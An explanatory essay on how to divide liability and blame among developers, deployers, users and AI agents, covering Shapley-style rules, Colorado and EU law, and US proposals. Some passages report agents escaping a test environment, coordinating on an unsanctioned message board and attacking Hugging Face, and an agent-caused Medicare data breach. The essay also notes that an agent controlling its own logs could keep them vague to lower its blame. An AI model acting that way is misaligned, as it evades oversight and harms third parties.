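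| Groups | Data supplier, base-model developer and fine-tuner (each) | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate parties | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Four suppliers; user | $12,500 | $12,500 | $50,000 |
| The three that built the model; deployer and user | $16,667 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| The three that built the model; deployer; user | $11,111 | $33,333 | $33,333 |

Each row has a plausible rationale. The second separates businesses that sell AI from the person who relied on it, the third separates building a model from using it, and the fourth follows the common division into developer, deployer and user. The Owen value's axioms require equal treatment of symmetric groups and of symmetric members within a group, but they do not determine how to group the parties.

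If ownership determines the groups, a company can change a stranger's share by selling a subsidiary. Another option is a weighted Shapley value that gives a merged company one unit of weight for each role it fills. The company in the example would then have a weight of 4 against the pharmacist's 1, and the shares would return to $80,000 and $20,000.

This only works if people agree on the roles. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides an AI system's production and use into five layers: choosing the objective, training, deployment, the user's prompt, and monitoring afterwards. The data supplier, base-model developer and fine-tuner all work in the first two layers, so equal shares per layer would charge them $40,000 in total instead of $60,000. Hilbert would grade each party's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the result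 was, rather than assign equal shares.

### One government or ten public bodies

The same problem affects credit. In another of Sempere's examples, with invented but plausible figures, an Indian state with 10 million inhabitants spends $60 million and vaccinates 3 million of them. A charity then spends $100,000 on reminders, and another 500,000 people get vaccinated. The reminders would have achieved nothing without the government's clinics.

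The government alone gets credit for the first 3 million vaccinations. The extra 500,000 needed both parties, so the Shapley value splits them evenly, giving the charity 250,000 and the government 3.25 million in total.

But a government consists of many bodies. Suppose ten of them, such as finance and health departments, were all necessary. Eleven parties then share credit for the 500,000 extra vaccinations, and the charity's share falls to about 45,450. Each public body gets credit for a tenth of the first 3 million and an eleventh of the extra 500,000, or about 345,450 in all.

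As a result, the charity's cost per vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, while the government side's falls from about $18.50 to $17.40. Sempere points out that the charity still looks much more cost-effective. But its advantage has shrunk from a factor of 46 to a factor of 8, and a less cost-effective charity could have fallen behind the government.

The Owen value restores the charity's 250,000 if the ten bodies are grouped as one government. But Sempere's list includes both national and state departments, and grouping these as two governments would leave the charity with about 166,700. The charity's counterfactual impact is 500,000 whether or how the bodies are grouped, and that is the figure a donor needs when deciding whether to pay for the reminders.

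### Colorado's two roles

Legislators face a similar choice about which roles a liability law will recognise. Colorado's 2026 law, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, recognises two, the developer and the deployer. It covers systems that materially influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire someone.

The law gives victims no new right to sue. But when somebody sues for unlawful discrimination under the state's existing laws, the court must allocate fault among developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation", according to the insurance publisher IRMI. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejects an applicant, damages are $100,000 and the court finds the developer 60 per cent at fault, the developer's share is $60,000 and the deployer's is $40,000.

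According to Mondaq, the law creates no new joint and several liability, so an applicant can't use it to make the deployer pay the $60,000 that a bankrupt developer owes.

Colorado's law also voids contract terms under which one company agrees to cover another's liability for its own discriminatory acts. Without this provision, a developer with enough market power could make every customer promise to reimburse it, so a developer found 60 percent responsible could end up paying nothing while the customer paid everything. Nguyen and colleagues treated developer and deployer as one company in their experiment partly because two businesses can divide liability between themselves by contract, a freedom that Colorado limits.

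The developer's paperwork is likely to be the most important evidence. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that a developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend, document or market. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, a comparison of the old and new laws by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, adds that the contract must not have allowed the use either.

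This exception can free a developer from liability even when its flawed model was necessary for the harm. If both companies were necessary and equally at fault, the developer would owe $50,000 for an intended use and nothing for an unintended one. Developers therefore have an incentive to define intended uses narrowly. But a narrow definition in the manual could fail to protect a developer that advertises broader uses, because marketed uses count too.

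The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, if Colorado's attorney general finishes the required rules by then, according to Davis Polk. The attorney general's office released draft rules for comment in August 2026.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

EU law deals first with compensating the injured person and only later with dividing liability among suppliers. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

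In the pharmacy case, the deployer would count as a manufacturer if it sold the app under its own name. Makers of defective components are also liable, and these would probably include the fine-tuner and the base-model developer. The data supplier's position is less clear, because the directive covers intangible components but does not treat mere information as a product. The pharmacist did not make anything and would be liable only under national negligence law.

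If several of these companies are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, so the patient could collect the full $100,000 from the deployer. The pharmacist's carelessness would not reduce this sum, because the directive does not let a manufacturer pay less when a third party contributed to the damage. A court could reduce it if the patient had been careless.

A company that has paid the patient can then seek a contribution from the other liable companies. The directive sets no percentages and leaves this second stage to national law. If a national court split the loss equally among the deployer, fine-tuner and base-model developer, the deployer would recover $66,667 and bear $33,333.

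There is one exception: a company that built a small software maker's software into its product can't recover from that maker if it gave up that right in their contract. If the fine-tuner was a small firm and the deployer had given up that right, the deployer would recover only the base-model developer's $33,333 and bear the other $66,667.

The directive's rules of evidence help courts decide whether a company is liable, but not whether the fine-tuner or the base-model developer should bear more of the loss. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

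Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss of data they do not use for work. A company whose systems an AI agent has hacked would have to rely on other laws.

### Two proposals in the US Congress

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, mainly addresses hacking by AI agents. Hawley announced the bill on September 29, 2026, and it has not become law. It would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that both developers and operators could face civil and criminal liability.

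A hospital that lost $100,000 to a hacking agent could sue whichever party had been reckless. If both were reckless, and both were necessary for the loss, each party's Shapley share would be $50,000. Assigning a fault to each role does not by itself determine how to split the loss or whether one party can recover from the other. Unless the final text covers these questions, courts would have to use ordinary state law.

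The evidence in such a case would concern what each party knew, because recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead describes the developer's duty as placing reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. A breach of that duty would be easier for a victim to prove than recklessness. If the standard is recklessness and both companies were merely careless, neither would owe anything under the bill.

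On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, an early version published for comment, according to Targeted News Service. The proposal would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

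In a coalition game, this proposal changes the developer's baseline from taking due care to never supplying the agent. Suppose a developer took every reasonable precaution, but a careless deployer gave the developer's agent access to a bank's systems, causing a $100,000 loss. The developer's Shapley share is zero if the baseline is due care and $50,000 if it is never supplying the agent.

Under Trahan's draft, the bank could sue the developer without proving carelessness. It would mainly need to show that the agent caused the harm. Whether the developer could then recover some or all of the money from the deployer is a separate question, and fault could still matter there. Strict liability to the victim is compatible with almost any final split between the two companies.

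An earlier Senate proposal, the AI LEAD Act, sets a clearer order of payment. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer was available and solvent. The developer would pay first, and the deployer's liability would mainly protect victims when the developer had disappeared or gone bankrupt.

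The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes another Senate bill that would make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when both contributed to a harm. The bill would treat a deployer that substantially modified a product as a developer. The EU directive similarly treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control. Under either rule, a deployer that fine-tunes a model could take on a developer's liability for the result if it changes the model enough.

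### When the developer is also the operator

These laws and proposals mostly assume that one company builds a system and another uses it. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI both developed and operated breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government was not told until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

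Suppose such a breach cost $100,000 and the portal's owner could also have prevented it with ordinary care. If OpenAI and the owner were the only players, an unweighted Shapley value would assign each $50,000 of the loss. If the base-model developer, fine-tuner, deployer and user had been four separate companies, and the breach had required all four, the owner would bear only $20,000. The careless victim therefore bears more of the loss when a single company fills all four roles. This seems backwards, since that company had four opportunities to prevent the breach.

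A court could correct for this by giving the company more weight. It could also ignore the number of roles and ask how much less careful the company was than the victim.

Other parts of the rules would have little effect when one company is both developer and deployer. If Colorado's approach applied to an incident like this, there would be no second company to share the fault. The developer could hardly argue that the deployer had used the system in an unintended way, because the developer had chosen the use itself. A right of recourse would be worthless without another company to recover from. Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, the victim could hold the same company liable by proving either reckless design or reckless deployment. The definition of a deployer in the Senate Judiciary Committee's text of the AI LEAD Act explicitly includes a developer that uses or operates its own system.

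The victim's main difficulty in such a case is getting evidence, because the company holds the records of how it trained the agent, what instructions it gave and when it noticed the breach. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that a White House task force said in October that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Prompt disclosure would have helped Australia more than any formula for dividing fault between developer and deployer.

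Another incident shows why the agents themselves should not be players. In July, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An investigation by the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had carried out the attack, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

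If such an attack also required the target's poor security, the target's share would be half when the company is the only other player. Counting the 700 agents as players instead of the company would make the target's share 1/701 if every agent was needed, or 700/701 if any one of them would have been enough. Counting the agents separately serves no purpose, because they have no money to pay with and the same company runs them all.

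The incidents have also exposed a gap in the EU's rules, because an agent that escapes during a test may belong to a system that no company has placed on the market. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability act that covers testing and development. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested something similar for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

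### Who should pay

Many of the arguments for making developers pay compare AI systems with other products. "They're a product," Hawley said at a Senate hearing that Roll Call covered, and he argued that people who make a product recklessly should be responsible for the damage. Van Sparrentak compared AI systems to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that making creators liable is the best guarantee of safety, and the Trump administration has cited existing liability law as an alternative to new AI rules.

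The economic argument is that a developer can fix a fault once for everyone. Suppose that checking the medical data would cost the base-model developer $60,000, while each deployer would have to spend $25,000 to test its own app. Testing the app is cheaper if there is only one deployer, but ten deployers would spend $250,000 in total to achieve what the developer could for $60,000.

The case for making deployers pay is that they decide where a system is used and what it can do there. In Hilbert's account, the deployer chooses the audience, the instructions and the safeguards, if any. Agency law, which makes people answerable for those who act on their behalf, fits this relationship well. A base-model developer may not know that its model is recommending doses. However, Hilbert points out that it is unclear how far agency law applies to the company whose training choices shaped the system,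 and that those choices were often the more important cause.

Dividing liability by share avoids having to choose, and it makes every party pay something for its carelessness. But small shares can weaken incentives. Suppose the five parties in the pharmacy case must split the damages equally whenever they all fail to prevent an injury. The deployer could prevent the $100,000 injury by spending $25,000 on tests. It would run them if it owed the full $100,000, but it has no reason to when they would save it only its own $20,000 share. If prevention would cost each of the other four more than $25,000, they won't prevent the injury either.

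Contracts could solve this problem. The other four could each pay the deployer $5,000 towards the tests, and all five would be better off. A negligence rule could also solve it if the court found only the deployer careless for failing to test. Both solutions depend on somebody knowing in advance who can prevent the harm most cheaply.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes tracing each party's contribution with a graph of how people, companies and AI systems affected one another, and using the graph to apportion culpability among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. A court would examine how the first agent pursued its goals, how well it could predict the consequences and what safety features it had. The court would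 treat these as evidence of the choices people made when designing and using the first agent.

Such a graph could show that a party was a null player, or that two companies' mistakes could each have caused the harm alone, but it would not give each party's percentage of the liability. Two courts could agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about whether to count the fine-tuner and the base-model developer as one party. Hilbert thinks existing law can handle most AI cases, but lists "who owes what share" among the four remaining gaps.

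The EU's two-stage approach seems the best of these options for injured outsiders. The patient has no contract with any of the companies and can't be expected to know how many there were. If the patient can collect from any liable company, splits and mergers don't change the compensation, as long as one of those companies is solvent. The companies then argue among themselves about the number of shares, which they are better able than the patient to settle in advance. But a company with a small part in the harm may have to pay a bankrupt company's share.

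### Who has to prove the shares

A victim who sues each party for its own share may need evidence about all of them. Suppose the patient can prove that the deployer and the pharmacist were careless but has no access to the other three companies' records. If the court divides the loss only among parties whose fault the patient has proved, the deployer and pharmacist owe $50,000 each. If it also assigns shares to the other three, the deployer and pharmacist owe $20,000 each and the patient recovers $40,000 of the $100,000 loss.

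Shifting the burden of proof would help in the second situation. A court could presume that each of the three other companies had been careless unless it produced records showing otherwise. If none did, each of the five parties would owe $20,000, and the patient would recover everything. However, a careful company with poor records would pay for an injury it did not cause.

Joint and several liability has a similar effect without any presumption about the other companies. The patient would prove the case against the deployer and recover the whole loss from it, and the deployer would then have to prove the other companies' shares. This may also be difficult, particularly if the base-model developer treats its training data as a trade secret. But the deployer can demand records and audit rights when it signs a contract, an opportunity the patient never had.

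Existing proposals differ in how much they ease the claimant's burden. The AI LEAD Act would still require claimants to prove their case on the balance of probabilities, but would let courts infer a defect from some incidents, according to PolicyRisk. The EU directive goes further by requiring courts to presume a defect or causal link when its conditions are met. Trahan's draft would make the developer's care irrelevant. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for AI developers at the Senate hearing. He also warned that laws against hacking can require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

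In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive for fault-based claims. Under certain conditions, it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output, which could have helped victims sue a careless deployer that was not a manufacturer. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and members of the European Parliament debated whether to revive it in October 2026. Stanciuc reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, said the EU's AI Act was already a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir's podcast about the debate, includes the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain as one reason to bring liability rules back.

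Better records would make all these rules easier to apply. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that companies should preserve their agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In the pharmacy case, that reasoning might show whether the assistant took the dose from the faulty text or made it up. If the assistant made up the dose, the data supplier would be a null player and the other four would owe $25,000 each.

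## Two automated vehicles at an icy junction

Good records can show what each party did, but dividing responsibility also requires a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters greatly when precautions can fail. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) describe two self-driving cars approaching an uncontrolled junction in snow, the first heading west and the second north. If neither brakes, they will collide. On the slippery road, braking would fail to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Neither brakes, and they crash.

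### From braking failures to shares

The cars collide only if both fail to stop, so the probability of a crash is the product of their probabilities of failing to stop. Mu and Najib define v(S) as the probability of a crash if the cars in S behave as they actually did and the others do whatever makes a crash least likely. At this junction, an absent car therefore brakes:

- v(both cars) = 1 × 1 = 1
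- v(first car) = 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, because the second car brakes but may not stop
- v(second car) = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2
- v(∅) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, because both cars brake and both may fail to stop

If the first car joins before the second, it raises the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6. If it joins after the second, it raises the probability from 0.2 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of these increases, (0.48 + 0.8)/2 = 0.64. The second car raises the probability by 0.08 if it joins before the first and by 0.4 if it joins after, so its Shapley value is 0.24.

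The shares sum to 0.88 because v(∅), which was zero in the earlier games, is 0.12 here. Even if both cars had braked, there would still have been a 12 per cent chance of a crash, and neither car is responsible for that part of the risk. Mu and Najib call the remaining 0.88 the attributable value. In a simpler example, a car will certainly be late if it turns left and has a 0.2 chance of being late if it turns right. If it turns left, its responsibility for being late is 0.8.

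After a real crash, though, the victims have lost the full amount. If the loss is $100,000, a court could order the cars' owners to pay $64,000 and $24,000, leaving $12,000 with the victims, or it could scale the shares up to about $72,700 and $27,300 to cover the whole loss. Scaling fits the ordinary legal standard better, because the failure to brake very probably caused the loss.

The car with better brakes gets more of the blame because its decision mattered more. If braking fails with probability a for the first car and b for the second, their shares are

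(1 − a)(1 + b)/2 and (1 − b)(1 + a)/2

Each car's share of responsibility rises as its own brakes become more reliable and as the other car's become less reliable. If braking had been certain to stop the second car, its share would have been 0.6 and the first car's 0.4. Mu and Najib think the second car's share should rise in this case, since it could have ruled out the collision by itself.

But the same formula rewards neglect. If the second car's owner had let its tyres wear down until braking never worked on ice, that car's share would fall to zero and the first car's would rise to 0.8. This happens because the calculation takes the condition of the tyres as given, just as it does the weather.

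These figures measure responsibility for a decision's effect on risk, not for a particular collision. If both cars brake and crash anyway, each has a responsibility of zero. If only the first brakes, the second has a responsibility of 0.08, no matter how bad the crash is.

Mu and Najib also use the shares to predict how cars would behave if they cared about responsibility. Each car maximises its expected reward minus λ times its share, where λ sets how heavily responsibility counts. Suppose λ is 10, braking causes a delay that costs each car 5, and the cars ignore their own repair bills. The second car never brakes, because its penalty for driving on is at most 2.4. The first car then faces a penalty of 6.4, so it brakes, and the probability of a crash falls from 1 to 0.2. (Mu and Najib's own numerical solution, in which the cars brake with probabilities of about 0.42 and 0.63, is unreliable.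 It uses a formula that gives a crash probability of zero when neither car brakes.)

### Six assumptions about an absent car

The table keeps the facts of the crash fixed and changes only what an absent car does.

| Baseline for an absent car | First car | Second car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes, with the brakes and tyres it has | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| Brakes, with good tyres that fail with probability 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
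| Brakes half the time, with the tyres it has | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Stays at home | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brakes only for traffic from the right | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Drives on without braking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, worn tyres are part of the second car's conduct, which removes the reward for neglecting them. The last row assumes that any other car would also have driven on, so it has the same form as the "someone else will" defense.

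The fifth row reverses the original result. In many countries, drivers at an uncontrolled junction must give way to traffic from the right. The second car is heading north and the first is coming from the east, so the second should have given way. If the first car did nothing wrong by driving on, it is a null player, and all the attributable blame falls on the second car, which has worse brakes. A driver with priority usually still has some duty to avoid an obvious collision, so a court might choose a baseline between the first row and the fifth.

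Mu and Najib's baseline suits an engineer who wants to know which car could have reduced the risk most. It is too demanding for most legal purposes, because the action that minimises the risk of a crash might be to swerve into a ditch. It also assumes that a car brakes when the harm is a crash but drives on when the harm is a late arrival, so adding a car's responsibility for each harm does not always give its responsibility for both.

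Triantafyllou and colleagues describe another junction where a purely outcome-based rule has an uncomfortable result. One driver ignores a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other obeys the law but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. If speeding counts as an available alternative, the law-abiding driver gets more blame. Under a due-care baseline, neither driver is blamed, because stopping at the sign would not have prevented the crash. Blaming the driver who ignored the sign therefore requires a reason other than the effect on this crash.

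### Adding costs and beliefs

Friedenberg and Halpern avoid part of the ditch problem by counting the cost of each alternative. Their formula, introduced earlier, multiplies the reduction in the probability of harm by (M − c)/M. For a group, the extra cost c includes the cost of coordinating, and the group's blameworthiness is the highest score among the alternatives. They adopt Young's three axioms, so the Shapley value divides this blameworthiness among the members.

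If braking has no downside, the first car alone could have lowered the probability of a crash by 0.8, the second alone by 0.4, and the two together by 0.88. The Shapley shares are again 0.64 for the first car and 0.24 for the second.

Now suppose a lorry is close behind the second car, and the danger of braking in front of it is a cost of half of M. The second car's blameworthiness as a group of one falls to 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.2. The best alternative for the two cars together is now for only the first to brake, which scores 0.8. The shares become 0.70 for the first car and 0.10 for the second. The first car's share has risen, although nothing about that car has changed, because it is now dangerous for the second car to brake instead.

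Friedenberg and Halpern found the same effect in a committee example. Five of seven members voted no on a bill that needed four votes to pass. One of the five believed that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could lobby at a cost of 100 each, raising everyone else's chance by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost 2,000.

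If all seven members had lobbied, the probability of the bill failing would have fallen by 0.453 at a cost of 700. With M at 5,000, a value that reproduces the published figures, the group's blameworthiness is 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390. The member's own share is 0.073. If changing her vote had cost only 500, her share would have been 0.120 and the group's blameworthiness would not have changed. If lobbying had raised each chance by only 3n points, the group's blameworthiness would have fallen to 0.317, but her share would have risen slightly to 0.079 because her own vote would have mattered more.

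These calculations depend on whose beliefs are used. Suppose each car assigned probability 1 to the other braking. By its own beliefs, the first car raised the probability of a crash from 0.12 to 0.6, and the second raised it from 0.12 to 0.2. Their degrees of blame are 0.48 and 0.08, which add up to only 0.56. Efficiency is guaranteed only when both degrees of blame are calculated from the same set of beliefs.

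Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whose beliefs to use. The person's own beliefs are a natural choice for moral blame, but a drunk driver may sincerely believe that driving is safe, so it sometimes makes more sense to use the beliefs the person should have had. A court dividing a fixed loss seems better off using one set of reasonable beliefs for everyone, because otherwise the shares would not add up to the whole loss.

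They also mention an objection to dividing group blame at all. The philosopher Cooper compared some group failures to a stew whose flavor comes from the combination of ingredients, so no ingredient is responsible for a definite part of it. Someone who accepts this would reject efficiency for moral blame.

### Better performance and more blame

The two cars each make one decision. Triantafyllou and colleagues study teams that make many decisions over time, so one agent's early choice can leave another with no good options later. Each agent has a policy, a rule for choosing actions in every situation it may meet. The team's shortfall is the expected total reward under the best possible policies minus the expected total under its actual ones, with later rewards counting for slightly less. For each group S of agents, v(S) is how much of the shortfall its members could have recovered by changing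 their policies while everyone else kept theirs.

Two of the paper's properties matter here. Rationality means that no group gets more blame than the shortfall it could have recovered. Performance monotonicity means that an agent's blame must not rise if it changes its policy, everyone else's policies stay fixed, and the team does at least as well as before. The table shows which rules guarantee each property and gives each rule's figures for the two cars.

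| Rule | First and second car | Efficiency | Rationality | Performance monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.64, 0.24 | Yes | No | No |
| Banzhaf index | 0.64, 0.24 | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual impact | 0.80, 0.40 | No | No | Yes |
| As much blame as rationality allows | Several splits of 0.88 | No | Yes | No |
| Average participation | 0.41, 0.28 | Weaker form | No | Weaker form |

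Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule can combine efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and performance monotonicity. Their proof uses two agents with three possible actions each. For example, the agents could be looking after a faulty server, and each could do nothing, apply a quick patch or make a full repair. The team earns nothing if neither acts. It earns 0.9 if either applies the patch, because the patch blocks a full repair. It earns 2 if neither applies the patch and at least one makes a full repair.

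At first, both agents do nothing. Either could have recovered the whole shortfall of 2 by making the repair, so by symmetry and efficiency, each gets 1 of the blame. Then the first agent switches to the patch, which raises the team's reward from 0 to 0.9 and reduces the shortfall to 1.1. The second agent can no longer improve anything, so it is a null player and gets no blame. The first agent's blame therefore rises from 1 to 1.1, even though its switch improved the result.

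This answer can be defended, because the patch took away the second agent's chance to help and only the first agent could now have done better. The figures 1.1 and 0 correctly describe who could recover the remaining shortfall. They are harmful as penalties, though, because an agent trying to minimise its blame would do nothing rather than apply the patch. Counterfactual impact gives the right incentive here, since the first agent's figure falls from 2 to 1.1, but it assigns the pair too much blame at the start, 4 in total.

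Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method called average participation, which leaves some of the total blame unassigned to improve incentives. For every non-empty group, it takes the shortfall that the group could have recovered and splits it equally among the group's pivotal members, those who could make a difference in at least one group. It then averages each member's shares over all the groups. The first car alone could have lowered the risk by 0.8, the second alone by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. The first car therefore gets (0.8 + 0.44)/3 = 0.41 and the second gets (0.4 + 0.44)/3 = 0.28, so about a fifth of the attributable 0.88 goes unassigned.

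In the server example, the first agent's blame falls from 1 to 0.73 when it applies the patch. The method guarantees that such a change of policy won't raise the agent's blame, but only if the set of pivotal agents stays the same. Here the set changed and the blame fell anyway. One disadvantage of equal splitting is that it shifts blame towards less influential agents. The second car gets 27 per cent of the blame under the Shapley value but 40 per cent under average participation.

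### How much blame goes missing

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a simulated grid with two agents. The first steered towards a goal, sometimes choosing badly, and the second could override it for a small penalty. The second agent chose its policy using an estimate of how often the first would steer well. A method with the right incentives should assign the least blame to the second agent when this estimate is correct, because its policy is then best for the team. Average participation and counterfactual impact passed this test, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not.

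A second simulation varied how many agents had to cooperate. Four agents repeatedly chose between an upper and a lower path, and always chose the upper one. Choosing the lower path would have counted 1, 2, 3 or 4 points, depending on the agent, towards a threshold the team needed to reach to succeed. The four thresholds required at least one, two, three and four agents, respectively, to change paths. Applying the rules to these thresholds gives the following totals, as percentages of the team's shortfall.

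| Fewest agents who had to change | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 125% | 33% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 7% |

The deliberate under-blaming is therefore small for the cars but severe when success needs a large team. In the last row, all four agents chose wrongly every time, and average participation assigns them a combined 7 per cent of the resulting shortfall. If these figures were used as penalties, a team that could succeed only by working together would have little reason to start cooperating. The Shapley value seems the better choice for such a team, despite its problem with incentives.

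Another set of experiments concerned incomplete evidence. Investigators rarely know an agent's exact policy and have to estimate it from a limited record of what it did. Triantafyllou and colleagues compared three ways of calculating Shapley blame when the true policies could lie anywhere within a known margin of error:

- Using the best single estimate typically over-blamed at least one agent, and did so more as the margin of error grew.
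- Using the plausible set of policies under which the team performs best kept the total from being too high, but could still over-blame an individual.
- Giving each agent the lowest blame that any plausible set of policies would justify never over-blamed anyone, but left more blame unassigned as the margin grew.

The third approach is named after the English jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With four agents, the approach took about 92 seconds to calculate on a laptop, compared with two seconds for the single estimate.

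The cautious approach showed a similar trade-off when applied to the other rules. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full information, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Counterfactual impact and the rule that maximizes blame under rationality assigned none, even when the margin of error was fairly small. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that low penalties can encourage bad behavior. An agent that controls its own logs might gain by keeping them vague, which is a good reason to set record-keeping requirements before an accident.

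### Rewarding members of an AI team

Developers of language-model agents use such figures mainly in training. A team of agents usually gets one score for the finished task, and the developer has to decide which agents' behavior to reinforce. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using Shapley values for this in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*. In their running example, a planner decides how to analyze some data, a database agent runs the queries and an analyst interprets the results.

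To find v(S), they would replay the team's conversation up to the first turn of an agent outside S. From then on, the members of S would write new messages, and the absent agents would either do nothing or be replaced by a frozen reference model. An evaluator would score each result between 0 and 1. Each agent's reward would be its Shapley value, which could be negative if the agent made the team worse.

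A judge, which could be another language model, would then label each of the agent's messages +1, 0 or −1, depending on how far it advanced the agent's overall contribution. An agent with a reward of φ and k messages would receive, for each message,

φ × [1/k + λ × (label − average label)]

where λ is now a constant that controls how much the labels matter. Take an agent with a reward of 0.3 and three messages labelled +1, 0 and −1. With λ at 0.2, the messages earn 0.16, 0.10 and 0.04.

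Failed tasks need a separate method, because a score of zero leaves no credit to divide among the agents. Yang and colleagues would search for the first message that put the team off track and train the agent to prefer a corrected version. Later messages that tried to repair the mistake could still earn credit. They suggest a binary search, which would need about six checks for a conversation of 64 messages. But a binary search is reliable only if a conversation stays off track after the first mistake, so a successful repair can make it unreliable.

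The baseline matters here too. Yang and colleagues state that the rewards add up to the team's score, which is true if absent agents do nothing and the empty team scores zero. But if the baseline is a team of frozen reference models that would have scored 0.5, and the actual team scores 0.85, the Shapley values add up to only the difference, 0.35. The cars' shares add up to 0.88 for the same reason.

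They also argue that an agent would gain almost nothing by duplicating a teammate's work. This is true of counterfactual impact but not of the Shapley value. Suppose the planner and the database agent are both necessary for a score of 0.9 and the analyst adds nothing, so their Shapley rewards are 0.45, 0.45 and 0. If the analyst learns to run the database agent's queries equally well, the score stays at 0.9, but the rewards become 0.60 for the planner and 0.15 each for the database agent and the analyst.

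The Shapley value can also discourage useful specialisation. Suppose a team has two members, a planner and a database agent, and absent agents do nothing useful. The database agent learns its planner's shorthand, which raises the team's score from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers the database agent's score without that planner from 0.6 to 0.3. If the planner alone scores 0.2, the database agent's reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5. This is the same problem with performance monotonicity that arose for blame, but here it affects credit.

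Yang and colleagues present a theory and report no experiments, so these effects may be rare in practice. They note that later work, including a 2026 system called SHARP, also applies Shapley credit to teams of agents.

### Naming a safety lead

Dividing blame after a failure does not ensure that anyone will prevent the next one. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion of responsibility, the tendency for each member of a group to do less about a problem than they would alone. They measured whether Anthropic's Claude models behaved less safely in teams than when one agent did the whole job, but did not calculate anyone's share of the blame.

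In the main task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. The agents could not meet both, so they had to choose which to favor. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

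A single agent consistently favored safety more than a team of one manager and eight coders did, but the gap varied widely. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of cases the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about one point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, so a model with a small gap on one task may have a large gap on another.

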